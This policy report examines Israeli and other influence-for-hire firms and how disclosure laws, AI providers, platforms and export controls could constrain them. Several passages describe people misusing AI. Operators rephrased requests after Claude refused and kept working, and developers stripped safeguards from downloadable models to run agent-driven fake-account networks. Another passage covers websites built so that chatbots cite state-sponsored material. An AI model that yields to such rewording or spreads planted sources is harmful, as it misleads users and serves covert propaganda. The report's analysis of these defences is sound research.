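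Joining Facebook groups is a common tactic, so the resemblance alone proves little. The overlap between the accounts is better evidence, though some of it could also come from two operators buying accounts from the same supplier. Viginum did not describe any server that hosted both the French sites and BlackCore's own pages. Dhiver made a more cautious claim than the report, saying only that the French operation "could" share characteristics with the firm's activity.

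### The training course in Angola

*BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (The Citizen Lab, 2026), published on September 17, adds most to what is known about the Angolan campaign. Citizen Lab researchers identified a training programme for Angolan government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation. A summary by Antipov (2026), in *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, gives further details.

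The course began on January 19, 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, so BlackCore would have been teaching in Angola while the smear campaign ran in France. Trainees learned storytelling, copywriting and how to steer traffic to their pages. They then launched real campaigns and reviewed the results with their instructors.

The campaign centred on Agita News, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet. A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" recorded each post's date and link, the groups where it should be shared next and the persona responsible for it. The Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that two of the five personas named in the spreadsheet were fake. One Agita News post reached nearly 200,000 views, and some deceptive posts drew about 20,000 reactions. These figures far exceed any in France, but they may include activity from BlackCore's own accounts, since the firm sold artificial engagement.

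The Citizen Lab rated the programme as highly likely. It matched an internal BlackCore report against accounts and pages that had existed, but could not directly confirm that the lessons took place or identify who attended. It tried to reach BlackCore before publishing but could not.

Unlike a Predator customer, who still needs Intellexa for new exploits, an official who has learned to invent a news page, write for it and spread its posts can carry on without the firm that taught them, at least until the platform deletes the accounts. A control that shut BlackCore down after April would have left the trainees with their skills.

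Other Israeli firms had worked in Angola before BlackCore, and demand for such campaigns continued after two of their networks were removed. In 2019 Facebook removed the Archimedes network, which had been active there. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Mind Farce* (2022) reports that in August 2022 Meta removed another network that posted about Angolan politics and traced it to an Israeli public relations firm. Viginum cites that case as a sign that the Angolan authorities had bought such campaigns before.

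According to *Uíge* (2026), from the Angolan news site Maka Angola, Angola now has a law against this kind of operation, Law No. 6/26, which took effect on August 4, 2026. It targets fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns, and requires platforms to report removals and sponsorship. Maka Angola thinks these measures are useful but fears that the law will let the government decide what is true. If the Citizen Lab is right about the course, the state that will enforce the law has been paying for training in the methods it bans, or at least sending staff to be trained.

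### New York, Scotland and Togo

French officials said in June that they also suspected BlackCore of meddling in elections in New York City and Scotland and of working in Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). The evidence varies a good deal among the three places.

Viginum counted at least 256 fake accounts that posted 1,400 comments between January 6 and May 8, 2026, mostly under posts by Scottish First Minister John Swinney, his party and his office. The link to BlackCore is indirect. The same accounts had boosted an invented charity called Sadaqah Palestine, whose website shared a mail server with one of the domains found beside BlackCore's. Overall, though, the accounts commented mostly on lifestyle topics and cryptocurrency, so they look like a network for hire that several unconnected customers could have used.

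The evidence from New York is thinner still. Some of the accounts later used in France joined neighbourhood groups there in October 2025, and two of them shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor. This does not show that his campaign knew about the accounts. Viginum found a TikTok account located in Israel that promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo. It also found that someone connected to the fake charity had ordered AI-generated videos apparently meant for viewers in Togo or Gabon.

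Antipov reports that Meta's August threat report described a network from Israel that used AI to write large numbers of comments suited to each post. The operators called the method "Mother-Child" because supporting accounts generated activity around a main post to widen its reach. The Citizen Lab thinks this network was probably BlackCore.

### A firm without a register entry

Viginum could not establish BlackCore's legal status and found that it was apparently missing from Israel's company register. BlackCore was most likely a brand used by people who traded through other companies. Viginum found that, of the names on the same infrastructure, Galacticos AI, SNI and Iron Mind legally exist, while BlackCore, Electric Marinade and Omri Systems seem not to.

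That does not make the registered companies the owners. A login page for one of the tools described it as an "Avatar Data Generator by Galacticos AI", and a version of the same tool was hosted on Iron Mind's domain. Either company could have written software that others used. Viginum also describes Yigal Unna as a central figure among these firms, citing his past as head of Israel's national cyber directorate and his earlier work for Unit 8200, an army intelligence branch, and the Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service. His business incubator supports Galacticos AI. Viginum does not attribute any campaign to him, and backing a start-up is weak evidence that he knows how customers use its product.

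Iron Mind is registered in Sweden, which may help France because a Swedish company has to answer to authorities inside the EU. An Israeli brand with no legal existence has no office to search and no accounts to request. The authorities would first need grounds to investigate Iron Mind, and shared software may not be enough.

The client is harder to identify than the firm. Dhiver said that Viginum works from open sources and cannot use them to trace whoever commissioned a campaign. TRT World quoted the agency's head, Brillant, as saying that investigators had not identified the sponsors, "if indeed they exist". BlackCore could have run the campaign on its own initiative, for instance to win business, but a paying customer is the more obvious explanation.

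The French outlet Blast blamed ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation whose posts the fake accounts had shared. Viginum recorded the sharing as one sign of foreign involvement but did not accuse ELNET of paying for anything. Operators can repost an organisation's material without its knowledge, either to give their personas a believable history or because they agree with the material.

In Angola, the apparent client is the government, so the country's prosecutors are unlikely to pursue the case. The French government wants to act but has not identified a client to act against.

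### What France did

Le Monde exposed part of the campaign on March 9, six days before the first round of voting, and most of the accounts at its centre quickly disappeared. The next day Viginum and a security source said that a foreign campaign had targeted two candidates, according to AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026). Viginum cannot order platforms to remove anything, so it passed technical details to the companies and left them to decide. Dhiver called this cooperation particularly effective.

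The legal response was slower. Reuters named BlackCore on May 13. A week later, Piquemal told the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, that the government had redacted and shelved the report on the affair, and demanded that France summon Israel's ambassador. Nuñez replied that the government was being open about an extremely serious matter. According to Mediacités (2026), no investigation of the firm had begun by then. The full technical report came out three weeks later.

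Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find out who was behind the smears. Israel is in a much better position to answer than Viginum, because its authorities can question people in Tel Aviv and demand records from the registered companies. Its export licensing may be less useful, since the tools Viginum described run fake accounts and do not break into phones. The sanctions on SDA would also be hard to extend to BlackCore, because they were based on Russia's conduct. In September the Citizen Lab still could not independently identify anyone who worked for BlackCore.

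### Whether exposure advertises the firm

SDA sent press coverage to its sponsors as proof of its importance, and BlackCore could in theory do the same. Official reports describe BlackCore's range of tools and its work in several countries, and Antipov's article makes the service sound almost like ordinary business software. A government looking to buy fake accounts could learn from such coverage that the firm exists and what it offers.

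BlackCore's behaviour suggests it did not share this view. After the press named it in May, its website, the related tool sites and its LinkedIn page disappeared. The French campaign also depended on secrecy more than Russia's operations do. Dhiver said the Russian groups want people to talk about them because the talk adds to the confusion. Readers who know Sophie is invented have no reason to believe her story, so exposure destroyed what the client was presumably paying for.

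The published results from France would also put off a careful buyer. BlackCore's demonstration page advertised 1,600 avatars on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but Viginum's figures show that avatars in such numbers achieved little there. Governments therefore have good reason to publish a campaign's reach as well as its methods. The Angolan figures would appeal more to buyers, and a client that controls its own prosecutors may not mind publicity.

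Some of the accounts and websites survived BlackCore's exposure. The account "Maxime Meireles", which had joined six French groups, became "Romi Shushan" of Tel Aviv, and another account from the French set moved to Israel in the same way. Iron Mind's sites were still online in June. Losing the BlackCore name probably lost its operators some customers and meant paying for a new website. They can sell under another name, and new clients will have no easy way to connect it with BlackCore's past, including its failures.

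## Disclosure rules and Israel's influence contractors

French investigators concluded that BlackCore was probably behind the smears in France's municipal elections, but could not find out who had paid for them. In the United States, the public can look up the client behind some foreign campaigns because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who try to influence Americans for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Israel is a good test of the law because one of its reported contractors worked in secret and others registered.

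### STOIC's secret campaign

In June 2024 The New York Times and Haaretz reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired STOIC, a Tel Aviv marketing firm, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, to influence American politics. The campaign mainly targeted Black Democratic members of Congress and young progressives, according to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*. Fake accounts posted AI-written comments under lawmakers' posts. The campaign used ChatGPT to write many of its posts, which included links to fake websites that promoted Israel's side (Truthout's *Israel Funding Covert Social Media Campaign to Influence US Politicians*).

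The ministry denied any involvement and said it had no connection to STOIC. The newspapers relied partly on documents that no court is known to have examined.

The week before, Meta and OpenAI had announced that they had removed accounts tied to STOIC (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI said the firm had used its tools to write articles and comments. Neither company named a client, since each could see what STOIC did on its own systems but not who was paying. Arab News' *Israel ran secret influence campaign targeting US lawmakers* (2024) reported that the accounts had more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, but that many looked like bots and the campaign never found a significant audience.

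### What the American law requires

Congress passed FARA in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. The act covers anyone in the United States who does political or publicity work at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, party, company or other "foreign principal". Its broad definition of political activity includes anything the agent does with the intent of influencing any section of the American public about US policy or a foreign government's interests. An agent who never meets an official may therefore still have to register.

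Agents must register within ten days of taking on a client and before they start work. They must file every written contract and the terms of any oral one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit B to Registration Statement*. Every six months they must report what they have received and spent. They have 48 hours to send the department a copy of anything they distribute, and they must label it conspicuously with their own name and their client's. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

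The act exempts accredited diplomats, lawyers who represent foreign clients in court, and ordinary private trade. People who lobby for a foreign company can usually register under the less demanding domestic lobbying law instead, but not if a foreign government is the main beneficiary. The act also exempts academic, religious, scientific and artistic work, but the department's rules deny this exemption to anyone who engages in political activities, so a contractor can't avoid registration just by publishing in the style of a think tank.

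The act would be harder to apply to STOIC, because it covers agents who work within the United States and STOIC's staff could write to Americans from Tel Aviv. Even if a prosecutor argued that posts aimed at American voters were enough, the prosecutor would still need Israel to extradite the suspects.

### The registered contracts

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for much of the race, registered his company Clock Tower X in September 2025. Piro, a New York media company, registered the following June. The German arm of Havas, a French advertising group, hired both for the Israeli government. Havas's German arm and the Israeli government both appear on a public form, whereas intermediaries helped to hide Team Jorge's clients.

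Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) describes Clock Tower X's original contract, and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports its later increase. The other sums come from a June filing by Clock Tower X (2026), Piro's registration on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and its attachments, and The Jerusalem Post's account of a later amendment.

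| Contractor and date of agreement | Sum | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X, September 2025 | $6 million, raised to $9 million that December | A US campaign against antisemitism with at least 50 million views a month, plus websites to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" |
| Piro, April 30, 2026 | $900,000 | A "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production, $190,000 for strategy and scripts and $100,000 for measurement |
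| Clock Tower X, June 2, 2026 | $31.5 million | "Digital Advertising" at $4.5 million a month from April to October |
| Piro, July 20, 2026 | $100,000 | Research and content about Israel for its Foreign Ministry |

"GPT framing" refers to influencing what chatbots tell their users. The largest contract, for $31.5 million, is the vaguest, describing the work in two words. Parscale filed it on June 7, more than two months after the period it covers had begun. News reports give Clock Tower X's total as $46.5 million, a figure that is not in the June filing and probably includes the roughly $15 million the company had already received.

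The six-monthly accounts give more detail on where the money went. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that Clock Tower X had passed $13 million to Republican strategy firms and Parscale's allies. SparkFire, a company whose AI holds personalised text conversations, got $6 million. It has texted Americans in the name of supposed "peace" organisations. Its figure of 45% for the share of its conversations that succeed is a sales claim. More than $500,000 went on advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

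Piro's best-known product is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which publishes reports on Israel and antisemitism. It published more than 100 in little more than a week starting August 6, 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). The magazine ran 12 of them through GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but the pace of publication and the lack of named authors also suggest that AI wrote the reports.

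Neither of Piro's work orders mentions a think tank or chatbots. Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro had received the $900,000, but The Jerusalem Post cautions that the filings prove the value of the contracts, not that Israel paid in full. The filings also do not show how much of the money went to the institute.

### From a labelled website to a chatbot's answer

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains that Parscale's team worked with Market Brew, a search modelling company his firm invests in, to build a simulated chatbot and test which pages it would draw on. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that writing pages this way only makes them more likely to turn up when someone asks a question, and does not persuade an AI system of anything.

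The team had created nine such websites by April 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counted at least 11. Each has its own identity, such as a fact-checking service, law blog or culture site. Most get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to an extract from the investigative news outlet Drop Site in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Hanover's reports suit the same purpose, because many of their titles are questions someone might type into a chatbot.

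All these sites carry a disclosure. In February 2026, Clock Tower X filed an article from one of them, Allyvia, that ends with a line naming the company and the State of Israel. Hanover also tells readers that it is government-funded and does not call itself independent or neutral. But the label is at the bottom of the page, and The Intercept points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, click through to the website and scroll down to find it.

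Journalists have tested whether chatbots use the material.

| Tester | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | None cited Clock Tower X's sites |
| Axios, April 2026 | ChatGPT | Cited none of the sites, although the query used wording from one |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Perplexity | Gave Allyvia as its top source on military cooperation with Israel |
| Politico, August 2026 | ChatGPT | Cited Hanover on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism |
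| The Jerusalem Post | Perplexity, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok used no sources |

In the Drop Site test, Perplexity gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for its source (YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract* (2026)).

The results show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Each tester asked only a few questions, and a chatbot's sources can change from one day to the next. The Jerusalem Post's question also nearly repeated the title of a Hanover report, which made a match more likely. Nobody has measured whether these answers changed anyone's mind. Americans' views of Israel worsened in the campaign's first months. In a Pew survey in spring 2026, 60% had an unfavourable view, up from 53% a year earlier. Views might have worsened more without the campaign.

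A citation at least gives the user a link that leads to the label. Drop Site also found signs that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had been trained on text from Parscale's sites. A chatbot trained on that text can repeat the sites' claims without a link, so the user can't trace them. The law requires the foreign agent to label the material, but not a company whose chatbot repeats it.

### What the register achieves

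The filings are still valuable. Identifying a likely client of STOIC took documents and two newspapers, and that client then denied everything. For Clock Tower X and Piro, reporters could read the client's name, the intermediary, the prices and the names of many of the staff in the filings. When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the websites, he answered, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", because his company had disclosed them. Piro also filed its material quickly. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows a first batch on August 7, the day after Hanover began publishing.

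The register mainly serves reporters, researchers and rival lobbyists, and people who never see their articles learn very little from it. Companies that run chatbots could, for example, match websites against the filings and show the sponsor's name beside an answer. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases where its chatbot Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer.

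Whether people register also depends on what happens to those who don't. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA cases to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage". *Checkmate goes global*, an issue of a lobbying newsletter, reports that, as a result, Justice Department leaders overruled a decision to continue the FARA prosecution of Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, but kept the bribery charges against him.

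The department can still ask a court to order someone to register, but the act has no civil fines. An ordinary public relations firm that ignores the law therefore risks little more than having to comply late. A secret campaign with fake accounts might count as similar to espionage, but the wording lets prosecutors decide. Clock Tower X and Piro both registered after Bondi's directive, so firms have reasons to register besides fear of prison. Piro's work order says the firm will disclose the services under FARA, which suggests that Havas expected it to.

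Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025, has two tiers. Under the ordinary tier, which covers most countries, people must register within 28 days if a foreign state directs them to influence an election, a government decision, a political party or a member of parliament. They do not have to register a public communication that makes its foreign origin reasonably clear. A campaign to improve Israel's image among the British public might therefore never appear on the register. The scheme does not require agents to publish their contracts. The stricter tier, which covered Russia and Iran when the scheme opened, applies to almost any activity that those states direct in Britain. Breaking its rules carries up to five years in prison, compared with two for the ordinary tier.

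The British approach focuses on states that the government considers dangerous and spares everyone else paperwork. Under the American approach, the public learns more about campaigns by friendly governments, which can also mislead people.

### The case for keeping declared advocacy lawful

Parscale says his sites correct false claims by Iran and support long-standing American policy. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the case for letting him work does not depend on whether he is right. Governments that are at war or need allies have reasons to address the American public directly, and Americans have reasons to hear them. Officials who could ban Israel's websites could also ban Ukraine's or Taiwan's. A ban would probably also push clients towards firms like STOIC, which file no disclosures. The Supreme Court accepted disclosure as an alternative to censorship in *Meese v. Keene*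 (1987), when it upheld FARA's labelling rules partly because they left people free to distribute the material.

Craig Holman of Public Citizen, an American consumer rights group, calls Israel's effort "anything but normal lobbying" and says he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. Drop Site points to the content, including an article that casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom the Israeli military killed in 2024. Disclosure labels do not correct false claims, but much foreign and domestic advocacy is misleading, and a law against it would have to apply to both. Some of the material also departs from the government's line. According to one Hanover report, the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents is weak, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that explanation.

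The argument for tolerance is strong when readers know whose advocacy they are reading, but weaker when a website looks independent and is built for chatbots that may omit its disclosure label. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, called Hanover a "perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. Congress could address this without a ban by requiring the sponsor's name in the headline or first sentence, where a chatbot would be more likely to pick it up. That might make the pages less useful to Israel, but contractors who defend their work as transparent would find it hard to object.

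## Cutting influence firms off from AI models and accounts

Disclosure laws only work on firms that declare themselves. Another approach is to deny an undeclared firm what it needs, much as the Entity List does to NSO Group by restricting its access to American technology. This works only if the firm depends on something scarce that a supplier can withhold. An influence firm needs software to write its posts, accounts to publish them and phone numbers to open those accounts. Private companies control most of these supplies, and they can drop a customer without permission from a court or a government.

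### What influence firms do with AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, ban customers who use them for covert influence and report on some of the cases. The table covers five operations that looked commercial. Its details come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and, for the Iranian case, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

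| Operator | What it used the model for | How far the campaign spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed service with clients in several countries | Running personas on more than 100 accounts and deciding which posts each should like, share, comment on or ignore | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Writing and rewriting articles for about 70 invented news sites | Category Two |
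| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Building software to profile Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Category Two |
| Private Chinese technology company, probably working for provincial governments | Writing comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, editing work reports and automating logins | No evidence of spread beyond its own activity |
| Iranian operators who resembled a firm for hire | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors under seven invented names; writing comments in bulk | Category Four for the articles, Two for the comments |

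The categories come from the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One means a campaign stayed within one community on one platform. Higher categories reflect spread to more platforms and into mainstream media, and then a policy response or a call to violence. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale in 2020, now investigates influence operations at OpenAI.

Influence operations usually score low on the scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, including STOIC's, rose above Category Two. But the scale measures spread, and a campaign can matter without spreading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this point with Anthropic's 2025 case, in which the service sought steady contact with ordinary users and did not try to go viral. In *Production,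 Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

OpenAI gave its highest rating so far to an operation that barely needed its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes Russian operators who ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

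OpenAI put this operation in Category Five, although it warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Losing ChatGPT would have been inconvenient, but they could still have sent the email.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. In the Iranian case, the operators had almost 100 articles published or syndicated by small and medium-sized outlets, while their bulk comments drew little engagement. They benefited most from editors willing to publish unknown writers, and editors can deny them this by checking who a writer is.

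### What a model provider can see and stop

Social media platforms usually see a campaign once its posts are circulating, but a model provider may see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting material. To find the 2025 service, Anthropic used programs that group and summarise large numbers of conversations and others that screen requests and answers for signs of abuse. It found BBS through its own detection systems and a Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI, which had caught someone returning to its platform after a ban. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for suspicious patterns.

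This early view can produce better evidence about a firm than reporters usually get. The 70 news sites looked independent, but they shared a hosting set-up, which let Anthropic connect them to one account and then to LKM. Anthropic also learned that BBS had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but found no sign that BBS won it.

Providers have had less success identifying clients. LKM's sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of which favoured the Congolese government in its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspected that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

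A ban may also come late. The LKM network's sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped from December onwards. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it had built a real audience, but the low engagement probably had more to do with the quality of the sites than with the speed of the ban.

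Banned customers also come back. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for a political party's supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in some countries, including China, but operators there hide their location. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned a year after OpenAI exposed it. The operation made videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

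Models can also refuse individual requests, which works about as well as a ban. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Claude refused several of BBS's requests, at least one of them after identifying a document as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

Stricter screening would also catch some honest customers, because many of these operators are ordinary marketing businesses. LKM is an advertising agency, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI traced a spam operation in 2025 to a marketing company in the Philippines. The Kenyan operator used the same template to praise a government minister and to promote shops. A request for 50 short posts in a casual tone looks much the same whether the customer is promoting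 a shop or hiding a political client.

The provider judges such cases alone, mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, and it may have its own interests at stake. One of the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 criticised the data centres its business depends on. The other was probably connected to accounts spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI does not seem to have exaggerated the threat, since it rated the second campaign Category One, the lowest category.

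### Social media accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can ban a firm from having accounts. In 2019 it deleted the pages of Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm, and banned the company itself, so it could remove anything it later traced to Archimedes without waiting for a new deception. Meta has since removed networks that it linked to other Israeli firms, including STOIC.

This kind of ban works only if Meta recognises the firm behind an account, which is hard when a brand like BlackCore can change its name. Even a customer with a payment record can go unnoticed for years, as Archimedes did. A ban by Meta also does not bind X or TikTok.

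Platforms can do more damage to influence firms by making accounts hard to keep. BBS's software had new accounts imitate real users for a while before BBS used them. The Chinese company in the table kept backup accounts and separated its accounts' activity to hide the coordination from Facebook. An account that survives long enough to gain followers is worth much more than a new one, which is cheap to open.

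### Phone numbers

Most platforms text a one-time code to a new user's phone to check that a real person is opening the account. Some businesses sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of one verification across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The table gives averages for the same service, first by the country of the phone number and then by platform. The country figures, from the University of Cambridge, cover the year to July 2025, and the platform figures come from bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*

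| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Britain | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| TikTok | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Facebook | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in an interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post. At these averages, verifying 10,000 Instagram accounts would cost about $1,000. At the Japanese price it would cost about $49,000, a small fraction of the €6 million that Team Jorge quoted for an election campaign. These sums don't include the work of keeping the accounts active.

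Rules do affect prices, however. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to laws that require photo identification. Such laws would deter a small operator more than a government client. They also hurt journalists and dissidents who need a phone that the state cannot easily link to them, some of whom governments target with spyware.

Britain has instead gone after SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and can send or receive messages through all of them. In April 2025 the government announced that it would ban them, mainly to fight fraud. The bill was still going through Parliament when the study's year of data ended, so the 10-cent British price is only a baseline for judging the ban's effect.

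The ban is likely to matter more on WhatsApp and Telegram than on Facebook. Other users can see a person's number on WhatsApp and Telegram, so someone posing as a British voter there needs a British number. Facebook does not show the number in that way, so an operator could use a cheap one from another country. The researchers found that prices for WhatsApp and Telegram appear to spike in countries about to hold national elections. They read this as a sign of demand from influence operations, although fraudsters and legitimate campaigns may also be more active then.

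### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, modify and run on their own computers. Once an operator has a copy, the developer cannot see what the model writes or take the copy back. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used Chinese models of this kind to run thousands of fake accounts.

According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, the groups turned the models into agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant instructions. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents had handled every stage of a campaign, and that developers had modified the models to get around safeguards. Investigators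 traced the activity to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former NSO Group employees. It used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 accounts, which posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models.

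Posting on both sides may have been a test, since a paying politician would normally want posts supporting only one, or a way for a firm to build a product to show future clients. In either case, Israeli voters were reading comments about their election without knowing that a machine had written them.

Sellek also gave the most useful figures on the limits of these tools. IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. Sellek did not explain why the other accounts did not work. If the platforms had already blocked them, the platforms' defences limited the project far more than any AI company could have, because the model was free and nobody could withdraw it.

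Some operators had already moved to downloadable models. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operators ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own equipment. But the two Chinese groups that OpenAI exposed in June used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not say why. They may have found it better or more convenient.

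This limits how much pressure OpenAI and Anthropic can put on these firms. A banned customer can switch to a downloaded model, which is probably good enough for short political comments, and the provider can then no longer see the work reports and target lists that helped to identify the firm. Bans still hinder firms somewhat, but the evidence that providers collect beforehand may be more valuable. Providers should therefore share that evidence with platforms and investigators, as both companies say they do.

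### The comparison with software flaws

Spyware vendors depend on working flaws in the latest phones, which are much scarcer than AI models or accounts because few people can find them. One patch from Apple or Google can stop every customer who relied on a flaw from breaking into updated phones until the vendor finds another.

No single fix disrupts an influence firm the way a patch can disrupt a spyware firm. If Meta deletes 1,000 of an influence firm's accounts, the firm's accounts on X keep working and replacements cost little. The nearest equivalent to a patch is a detection method that catches all the accounts a seller has produced, because it can make many customers' accounts unusable at once. Even then, the firm loses only its accounts and can reuse its software and personas.

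Surveillance vendors may need fake accounts as well. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user was building a system to sort people on social media in Iran and the Gulf by location and political loyalty, and had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. In 2023 the Forbidden Stories consortium described an S2T brochure that offered fake accounts for getting into private chat groups, followed by attempts to break into members' devices. Anthropic stopped the project at its pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used those later steps on real targets.

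## How each spyware control would apply to influence firms

OpenAI can close an influence firm's account and Meta can delete its pages, but neither can freeze its money or make it name its client. Governments have frozen the assets of spyware vendors, and courts have tried to make them hand over files. These tools worked because the spyware trade had weaknesses, such as a product that lawmakers could describe, heavy debts and a wish for American customers. Influence firms share only some of these weaknesses.

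### What an export licence would have to define

Lawmakers could license spyware systems because the software, unlike ordinary office programs, defeats a device's protections. With that definition in law, German prosecutors could bring a case against FinFisher's managers.

Like an honest marketing agency's tools, an influence firm's tools open accounts, write text, schedule posts and count reactions, and they do not have to defeat any security protections. BlackCore's program for finding the main Facebook groups on a topic would be just as useful to a garden centre. GoLaxy's platform uses a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. Requiring an export licence for such software would affect thousands of harmless exporters.

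Agreeing on a definition would also take years. Fidler blames part of the failure of the spyware rules on disputes over wording, and spyware was easier to describe than what influence firms sell. She adds that under US rules, using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. Clients of influence firms often don't even get to use the software. They may receive only a report, while the firm keeps the accounts and software.

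A government could control a narrower item, such as software specially designed to create and run inauthentic accounts in bulk. That would cover Team Jorge's AIMS platform but not a firm that tells a general-purpose AI agent to open the accounts, as IntelEye reportedly did. It would also restrict researchers who build fake accounts to test platforms' defences, and security researchers had a similar complaint about the Wassenaar entry. IntelEye's co-founder called his project defensive research, and a licensing officer would have no easy way to check such a claim.

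Governments could instead license the service. Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools since 2015, and Israeli firms need a licence even to market a defence export. A similar rule for influence firms would have to describe what a firm does and for whom.

### A four-part test

An illustrative test, which no government has adopted, would require a licence for any campaign that meets four conditions: the client is a government, the firm uses invented identities, the audience can't see who is paying, and the audience is abroad.

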